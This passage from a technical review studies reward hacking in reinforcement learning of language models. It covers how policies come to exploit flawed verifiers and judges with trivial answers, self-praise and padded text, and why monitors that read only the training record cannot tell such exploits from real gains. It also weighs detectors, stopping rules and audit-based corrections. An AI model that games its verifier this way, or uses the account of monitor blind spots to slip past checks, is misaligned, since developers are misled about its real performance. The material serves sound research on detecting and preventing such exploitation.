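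An audit that finds no exploits is much weaker evidence about the next steps. If it covers n responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 responses, that is 0.3%. When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed verifier, the odds of an exploit grew by about 11% per step. At that pace, a rate of 0.3% would reach 25% in about 44 steps. An audit of 100,000 responses would lower the limit to 0.003%, but a rate that low would still reach 25% in about 86 steps.

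Those figures describe a policy that already knows the exploit and whose use of it grows at a constant pace. A policy that doesn't know the exploit may go without using it for far longer, as the checkpoints with low combined scores did over the next 20 steps. So a developer who wants to keep training needs to know what the policy can already do, as well as how often it exploits the verifier. The exploit rate matters more to a developer who stops training there, although an audit can count only the exploits the auditor can recognise, on the kinds of problem it includes.

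## Stopping with only the verifier's record

Auditing a checkpoint requires a person or program that can recognise wrong answers the verifier accepts. A developer without one still has the training record, which contains every prompt, response and reward, and the policy's parameters at each step. If true reward rises and then falls, a signal in this record that marked the peak would help the developer decide when to stop.

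### Why the highest verifier reward comes too late

The obvious rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest verifier reward. On a rise-and-fall curve, this picks a checkpoint after the peak, because verifier reward keeps rising while true reward falls. The analysis by Moya and colleagues makes this exact. If training follows the gradient g of the average verifier reward J, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \lVert g \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

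Verifier reward can never fall, so no earlier checkpoint scores higher than the last one. Real training is noisier, but in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, verifier reward was highest at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. Scoring held-out prompts with the same verifier doesn't help if the exploit also works on those prompts.

A developer could look at the shape of the training reward curve instead, but a sudden surge wouldn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the verifier. Reward surged in the mathematics runs of Huang and colleagues as the policy switched to answers such as "{", and it could also surge when a policy discovers a much better way to solve the problems.

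### Two worlds with the same record

Moya and colleagues prove that this ambiguity affects every rule based on the record alone. The made-up rise-and-fall run from the first section shows why. Suppose that there is one problem and that the verifier accepts two answers to it, A and B:

| Point in training | A | B | Verifier reward | True reward if only A is correct | True reward if only B is correct |
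|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| End | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If only A is correct, the developer should stop in the middle. If only B is correct, the developer should train to the end. Now imagine running the training once in each world, with the same starting policy and the same random numbers:

1. The policies are identical at the start, so they write the same responses.
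2. The verifier accepts A and B in both worlds, so the rewards are the same.
3. The same responses and rewards lead to the same update, so the policies are still identical at the next step.

Repeating these steps produces identical records in both worlds, however long training lasts. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same result in both.

Moya and colleagues draw two conclusions, the first about detecting whether the verifier has accepted any errors. In a third world, A and B are both correct. The record is the same again, so a monitor that raises an alarm when B is wrong also raises one when both are correct, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

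The second is about identifying which accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that labels B wrong is right in only one of the first two worlds. If it guesses at random, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Knowing that some accepted answer is wrong doesn't help, because that is true in both worlds.

The same reasoning applies to stopping. Stopping midway through training loses 0.40 of true reward if only B is correct, and training to the end loses 0.20 if only A is correct. Randomising between the two still loses at least 0.13 on average in one of these cases.

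### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that it has no false negatives, and that nobody has outside knowledge of which answers are correct.

A developer who adds new tests during the run breaks the first assumption, and responses that fail the new tests provide information the old record lacked. The second assumption isn't essential. Moya and colleagues point out that allowing false negatives only adds possible worlds, and the indistinguishable ones are still among them.

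The third assumption matters most. The proof treats A and B as labels without content. If A is a worked solution and B is "{", anyone who knows what an answer to a maths problem looks like can rule out the world in which only B is correct. So the result shows that no method works in every world compatible with the verifier. It doesn't show that a monitor will fail on a particular task, or how likely the worlds are in which it would fail.

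The record does support a much weaker kind of guarantee. If K is the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, then the probability of an accepted error can't have changed by more than

$$\sqrt{K/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the limit is 100 points, which excludes nothing. Under exact gradient training, a KL penalty of strength β keeps the divergence K below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting acceptance rate. With p₀ = 0.25 and β = 0.01, the penalty strength that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the bound is 75. Lowering it to 0.02 would take a β of about 37, which would leave the policy almost no room to learn. The developer would also need to know how often the starting model produces accepted errors.

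### Outliers in a reward model

Researchers nevertheless claim that several methods can detect exploitation during training without labels for the policy's responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents one for policies trained against a reward model.

Their reward model first compresses each response into a vector S and then computes the reward from S. Training maximises

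$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

Here X is the text, Y is which of two responses people preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the vector for predicting people's preferences, and the second penalises it for keeping other details of the text.

To look for exploitation, the researchers compare the policy's responses with those of the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started:

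1. Compute the vectors of the supervised model's responses, and take their mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. For a response from the policy with vector s, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). It measures how far s is from the mean, relative to how much the supervised model's responses vary in that direction.
3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of the supervised model's responses should be that far away, assuming that their vectors follow a Gaussian distribution.

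The share of flagged responses is the *Mahalanobis outlier probability*. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training early when it signals severe exploitation.

Suppose the vectors have two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean along the first dimension has D² = 1, and about 61% of ordinary responses have a D² at least that large. A response 2 units from the mean along the second dimension has D² = 16. Only about 0.03% of ordinary responses have a D² that large, so the method flags it.

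Miao and colleagues tested the idea on 15 datasets, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled responses as exploits if they showed common patterns of reward hacking. The exploits were consistently much further from the supervised model's responses than the policy's other responses were. Ordinary reward models did not show this pattern, so the compression seems to matter.

They also used the distance as a penalty during training. With Llama2-7B as the policy, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's responses in 39% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and the unpenalised policy's in 16%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28% and 24%. The distance therefore seems to provide some information about quality, at least as measured by GPT-4. But GPT-4 also labelled the exploits, so both results would miss errors that it doesn't detect.

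If the Gaussian assumption holds, the method falsely flags only 1% of the supervised model's own responses. False alarms would be more worrying for a policy that improves by doing something new, because its responses could also be outliers. In these tests, though, most responses that didn't exploit the verifier were not outliers.

The method could also miss exploits that the starting model already produces. If they are common enough to shape the mean and covariance, they won't look unusual when training makes them more frequent. This would be a problem in the leaky coding tests that Zhang studied, where most of the rewarded errors seem to have come from the starting model.

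### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy using judges that scored its answers against a rubric it never saw. Their *self-internalization gap* measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble its reference answers, which are the ones it would write if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they give the policy 300 prompts with the rubrics included and sample ten answers to each. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

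$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap, Δ, is −0.3, so each token is on average about 74% as probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, Δ approaches zero. If the policy starts learning some other way to score well with the judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again. The rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest Δ.

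In the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the score from the panel of stronger models was between 0.91 and 0.97. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training. With the strong judge, it kept rising almost to the end, which matched the policies' continued improvement on the panel's score.

The researchers also compared three policy sizes in medicine, all trained with the weak judge. Δ and the panel's score peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion policy, Δ peaked at step 325, but the panel's score was highest at step 400, the end of the run, so stopping at the peak of Δ would have been premature. Across the three sizes, the checkpoint where Δ peaked scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below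 for the checkpoint with the highest verifier reward.

Even the naive rule lost less than 2%, because the panel's score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, so a run in which an exploit destroys the policy's skill would be a more useful test. A peak is only recognisable once Δ has started to fall, so a developer has to train past it and then return to a saved checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether the gap could mislead by closing just because answers written with the rubric got worse or because answers got longer. In the weak-judge runs, the panel's score for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Greater length did not always close the gap, which stalled with the weak judge even though answers in medicine became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge.

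The first check also shows where the extra information comes from. Before any reinforcement learning, the starting model scored 0.75 in medicine when given the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without it. The model could already write good answers by the rubric's standard, so its own answers could serve as a target.

That standard is also the method's main weakness. In the panel's ratings of medical answers without a rubric, on a seven-point scale, training with the strong judge raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The gap kept closing throughout this run, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. It can show when a policy stops learning the rubric, but not when the rubric stops being a good guide to answer quality. Each setting also had only one training run.

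### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a language model agent that searches the log for the start of exploitation. For each training step, the agent can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not which part of the score came from the planted bonus in the CHERRL environment.

The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy may be exploiting, and writes code to count how often that feature occurs. It then searches the steps in between for the point where the feature starts to spread. If no guess holds up, it finishes without raising an alert.

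The table compares the best version of the agent with a general coding agent (Claude Code running an Opus model) and a simpler monitor that reads three responses, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The reference onset comes from the planted bonus, which none of the detectors had access to.

| Run | Reference onset (step) | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Simple monitor |
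|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 90 | no alert |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 110 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The log-reading agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the exploit spread so gradually that the reference onset is uncertain. The agent's dates varied by only about 8 steps between repeated trials, and a search cost about five cents. The simple monitor missed half the runs, and giving it the scores didn't reduce the number it missed. This suggests that comparing steps matters more than seeing the reward.

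These are good results for dating exploitation in a finished run, but they don't show that the agent could stop a run in time. The agent had the whole log, including late responses in which the exploit was obvious. At step 120 of a live run, those responses wouldn't exist yet. In one exploratory trial with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with rewarded words and dated the start of exploitation to step 631 instead of 116.

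The agent's false-alarm rate is also unmeasured, because all six runs in the comparison contained exploitation and Wang and colleagues didn't score the agent on the two runs that had none. This matters because the agent sometimes found the right date for the wrong reason. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, another version of the agent was off by one step but described the exploit as a formatting template. It had noticed a change in the responses without working out what the judge was rewarding. A harmless change in style could plausibly trigger an alert too.

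Even a perfectly dated onset needn't be the right place to stop, since true reward can peak well after exploitation starts.

### Why the methods don't contradict the proof

All three methods rely on something the proof excludes. The outlier method uses human preferences and treats the supervised model's responses as normal. The self-internalization gap rests on the assumption that answers written with the rubric in view are good. The log-reading agent relies on what a language model has already learned about good answers and common exploits. The probes that forecast exploitation in Beigi and colleagues' coding runs also relied on outside information, because the researchers already knew which of the programs they showed the policy were exploits.

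If B were the correct answer in the two-answer example instead of A, the policy's log-probabilities would be the same, so the self-internalization gap would peak at the same step. The agent would read the same log and give the same date. The outlier method would also give the same result, unless the people who supplied the preferences had known that B was correct. Each method therefore picks the right checkpoint only if its assumption about good answers is true for the task.

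That assumption is fairly safe when an exploit is easy to recognise, such as self-praise at the end of a medical answer or a lone "{" in place of a solution. It is much less safe when a wrong answer looks right, such as a sum that is off by 5% or a program that passes three tests and fails a fourth. The tests of these three methods all used open-ended responses scored by reward models or judge models, so they provide little evidence about such errors. Combining the methods may not help much, because all of them could miss a wrong answer that looks right.

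A developer who can check whether even a few accepted answers are correct can better decide when to stop training. In the two-answer example, learning that B is wrong rules out the possibility that only B is correct, so the developer no longer has a reason to train to the end.

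## Stopping with some knowledge of the true objective

A few audits can show that a particular kind of answer is wrong. Finding the best checkpoint takes many more, because the developer has to measure true reward at several points in training and tell a real decline from random variation. The developer could instead use the labels from those audits to correct the training, and an evaluation of early stopping should account for that alternative.

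### How many audits a comparison takes

Suppose a developer audits n responses from each of two checkpoints, on separate random prompts, and both checkpoints are right about half the time. The standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the observed gap. If that gap is 5 points, the interval excludes zero once there are about 770 audits on each side of the comparison, or 1,540 in total.

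Even then, the developer would miss a real 5-point decline about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 5 points as above. Detecting the decline with 80% probability takes about 1,570 audits per checkpoint, and detecting it with 90% probability takes about 2,100. Excluding zero from the interval takes only about 190 audits per checkpoint when the observed gap is 10 points, but about 4,800 when it is 2 points.

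Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed to compare them, because prompts that both solve or both fail add no noise to the difference. If only one checkpoint is right on just 20% of prompts, about 300 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point gap.

The verifier can also save audits. If it never rejects a correct response, the developer only needs to audit accepted ones, and can measure the acceptance rate p on thousands of responses for free. The variance of the estimated true reward then falls from p_G(1 − p_G)/n to

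$$\frac{p_G\,(p - p_G)}{n}$$

With p_G = 0.5 and p = 0.75, this halves the number of audits. The saving disappears as p approaches 1, which happens when an exploit takes over.

A further problem is that the highest measured score among many checkpoints tends to be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer audits 770 responses from each. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 2.8 points too high on average. With 100 audits per checkpoint, it will be nearly 8 points too high. The highest-scoring checkpoint may still be a sensible choice, but the developer needs a fresh set of audits to estimate its true accuracy.

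### Rules for stopping on a noisy score

A held-out test can replace repeated audits, but it needs a trusted checker as well as new prompts. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meanings, saves a checkpoint at every update and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on fresh prompts. But that accuracy comes from the same judge that supplied the training reward, so the fresh prompts only guard against memorisation.

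A developer with a trusted score still needs a rule for when to act on it. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run once its score has fallen at two evaluations in a row, then keeping the best saved checkpoint. The rule is meant for shared computing clusters, where stopping one run frees its processors for others. In the paper's main test, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy runs. Of all the runs it stopped, 98.3% had reward hacking.

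These figures come from simulated training curves, which the researchers generated from formulas without using a language model. In 60% of the simulated runs that used a reward model, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it kept rising apart from random noise. The rule therefore only had to separate curves with a clear peak from curves without one. A rival rule that watched for a levelling-off in the training loss caught only 38% of the hacking runs, but the simulator gave both kinds of run the same sort of loss curve, so the loss contained little information that could distinguish them.

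The researchers also varied the noise in the score. The second column below, added for this report, gives the number of audited responses that would produce each level of noise if the score is the share of correct answers and is near 50%.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Equivalent audits per evaluation | Stopped runs that were hacking | Hacking runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
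| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

So a hundred audits per evaluation would be enough to catch most of these large declines. The rule also saved more computing time when the developer evaluated more often. It saved 24% of the planned computing time with an evaluation after every 5% of training, 10% with one after every 15%, and less than 1% with one after every 30%.

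Real healthy runs often level off, which the simulated ones never do. On a flat stretch with independent noise, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any order, so they fall twice in a row one time in six. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop a flat run about 52% of the time. Stopping does no harm if the run has finished improving, but the rule would also end a run that was about to recover, such as the arithmetic run with the unreliable "python" exploit.

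Zhang and colleagues name replaying the rule on real training records as the main test still missing.

### When the verifier's error has a known limit

Instead of auditing each checkpoint, a developer might know a limit on how often the verifier is wrong. If it accepts at most a fraction f of wrong responses and rejects no correct ones, then true reward must be at least

$$p_G \ge \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

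With a verifier reward of 0.90 and f = 0.32, true reward is at least 0.85. With f = 0.83, that lower bound drops to 0.41. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as it checked answers from stronger models. A limit measured on the starting model's responses may therefore fail later in training. In the arithmetic runs where the verifier accepted near misses, f rose almost to 1, so the formula no longer guaranteed any true reward.

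*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by limiting the disagreement between the two *rewards*, which stays fixed as the policy learns. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. Average reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The paper measures the disagreement between two rewards by the angle between their directions.

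Suppose the developer knows that this angle is at most θ, and that the next training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the verifier reward. The true reward's direction could be as much as θ further away, so the step is certain to improve true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90°. That is the same as

$$\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$$

The developer can calculate cos φ, because it is the verifier reward gained per unit of change in the policy, divided by the largest gain per unit in any direction. The rule is to stop when this ratio drops below sin θ. Training can continue until the ratio is 0.17 if θ = 10°, but has to stop at 0.87 if θ = 60°, when it has become only slightly less efficient. Under steepest ascent, the ratio never rises, so once it drops below sin θ it stays there.

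Karwowski and colleagues tried this in small simulated environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but the rule gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could decline, even if the actual reward would have kept rising.

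If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule. Setting θ too high is safe but stops training even earlier. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, so the developer would again need audits. The method also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a language model, the situations include every possible partial response, so a developer could only estimate these frequencies from samples.

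More recent work limits the amount of training by the amount of data behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. Let K be the KL divergence from the starting policy, σ the spread of true reward among responses, and N roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. Under their assumptions, the average gain in true reward is at most

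$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2N)\}}$$

With 300 relevant comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.4, so moving the policy beyond that KL divergence can't raise this ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the useful divergence.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. But they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one with reinforcement learning. Their theory also treats the true rewards of different responses as independent and assumes the comparisons are accurate apart from random noise. The ceiling is therefore a reasonable guide to how much training a small dataset can support, but not to when a policy will start to exploit a systematic flaw.

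### A KL penalty instead of a stopping point

Many developers use a KL penalty to limit how far a policy moves from its starting model, which doesn't require them to choose a stopping point. Gao and colleagues compared several penalty strengths, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping would. At the same distance, the penalised policies got a higher score from the reward model they were trained on, so the gap between that score and the gold reward was larger.

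If this result holds generally, a developer who saves enough checkpoints from one run without a penalty can choose from about the same policies as a developer who does a series of runs with different penalties. The first developer can choose a checkpoint after seeing the audits, while the second has to set each penalty's strength before training. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

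Later findings fit this only in part:

- **Training directly on preferences.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula also described how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with KL divergence. Adding a correction for response length changed the trade-off between the two but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.
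- **Stopping with a detector.** Miao and colleagues used their outlier measure to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy. GPT-4 rated the result above that of a run with a KL penalty. They attribute this to the penalty restricting what the policy could learn, but a different penalty strength might have narrowed the gap.
- **Random verifier errors.** Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty.

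The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains the last finding. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, while the penalty β stays the same. The exponent that favours correct answers therefore falls from 1/β to J/β. With J = 0.4, the penalty acts as if it were 2.5 times as strong. Training longer can make up for the weaker signal only when there is no penalty.

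A strong penalty can also prevent training from reducing the hack share, as it did in Li and colleagues' multiplication runs. A penalty resembles early stopping only when both would leave the policy at a similar point on the same path.

### Using the labels to keep training

A developer who can label responses doesn't have to use the labels only to choose a checkpoint. Moya and colleagues use them to change the direction of training, in a method they call *projected audit correction*:

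1. Audit a random selection of the responses that the verifier accepted.
2. From the errors found, estimate h, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Moving the policy against h makes such errors rarer.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of verifier reward.
4. Subtract the remainder, multiplied by a strength λ, from the ordinary update.

The correction added to the ordinary update g is then

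$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Step 3 ensures that the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any reduction in accepted errors must bring an equal increase in accepted correct responses.

For example, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.5). The ordinary update raises accepted errors at a rate of 0.6 and correct responses at 0.4. With λ = 4, the correction is (0, −2), which lowers the rate for accepted errors by 1.0 and raises the rate for correct responses by 1.0. Accepted errors now fall at a rate of 0.4 and correct responses rise at 1.4, while acceptance still grows at 1.0. Without step 3, the correction could have reduced both acceptance and correct responses.

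Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training reduced correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. When they audited every accepted response, the policy reached 97.2%, and when they audited a random quarter of them, it reached 95.2%. Stopping early could not have done nearly as well, because true reward was falling and the best checkpoint was probably close to the starting model.

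This is strong evidence that labels can be more useful in training than in checkpoint selection, but the setting was very favourable. The policy had half a billion parameters, there was one planted exploit, and the labels were exact. The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy makes, although partial coverage works if the audited errors are similar enough to the rest. Sparse auditing also makes the estimate noisier, because with a 1% chance of an audit, each error found has to count a hundred times. If auditors mistake an exploit for a correct answer, the correction could move some probability from other errors to that exploit.

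Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. In settings where the faulty verifier alone led to a plateau, using the correct one every 10 steps brought true reward close to the level of a clean run, though more slowly. In settings where it led to a collapse, using the correct one every 10 steps only delayed the collapse, but using it every 2 steps prevented it.

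In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything and gave almost no training signal, so the policy learned mostly from the steps with the correct verifier. This is good for true reward, but the policy would still have the habit of using the trigger if training went back to the faulty verifier alone.

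The correct verifier here was a program, so its labels cost nothing. With 256 responses per step over a 500-step run, using it every 10 steps to prevent a plateau takes 12,800 labels, and using it every 2 steps to prevent a collapse takes 64,000. Measuring ten checkpoints fairly well, with 770 responses each, would take 7,700 labels. Preventing a plateau therefore takes less than twice as many labels as the audit, while preventing a collapse takes about eight times as many.

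Much sparser labels can be enough in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports runs in which a policy eventually learned to make an evaluator model approve wrong solutions. Early stopping based on validation accuracy could avoid the resulting collapse but did not fix the evaluator's weakness. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

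Whichever method a developer uses, they have to keep some audit labels out of training. A policy trained on all of them may have learned to exploit the auditors' mistakes too, and the developer would have no independent labels left to evaluate it with.

### When stopping is worth it

Stopping works best when exploitation starts late and true reward then falls far enough to measure. Two of Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs meet both conditions, and about 100 audits per checkpoint would be enough to detect the loss of their 14-point gain. In the medical and science runs with rubrics, the last checkpoint scored within about 2% of the best, so finding the best one could take thousands of audits and would gain very little.

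If exploitation dominates from the start of training, no later checkpoint is good. For example, a developer who audited the access-control runs could discard the policy that had learned to pad its explanations, but would then have only the starting model.

Early stopping also gains little when training plateaus, here because the policy never learned the missing skill. In the arithmetic runs that rewarded near misses, for instance, an earlier checkpoint would not have closed the gap to a policy trained with a correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case with a model as the verifier. The policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, so a better verifier improved the policy far more than a better stopping point could have.

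Stopping during a plateau in true reward can still help a developer who plans to keep using the verifier after training to filter the model's answers. If errors that the verifier accepts are replacing answers that it rejects, true reward stays the same, but the verifier catches fewer and fewer of the model's mistakes.

Even if the developer stops training at the right time, the policy loses the chance to finish learning skills it was still improving. These are likely to be the harder skills, just as networks in supervised training learn rare but correctly labelled examples late. An average over all prompts can hide this loss. The developer could audit easy and hard prompts separately, but each group would then need several hundred audits per checkpoint. If the hard prompts are still improving when exploitation begins, it makes more sense to correct the verifier and continue from the early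 checkpoint than to stop there. Continuing with the old verifier would probably bring the exploit back, and quickly if the checkpoint has already learned it.
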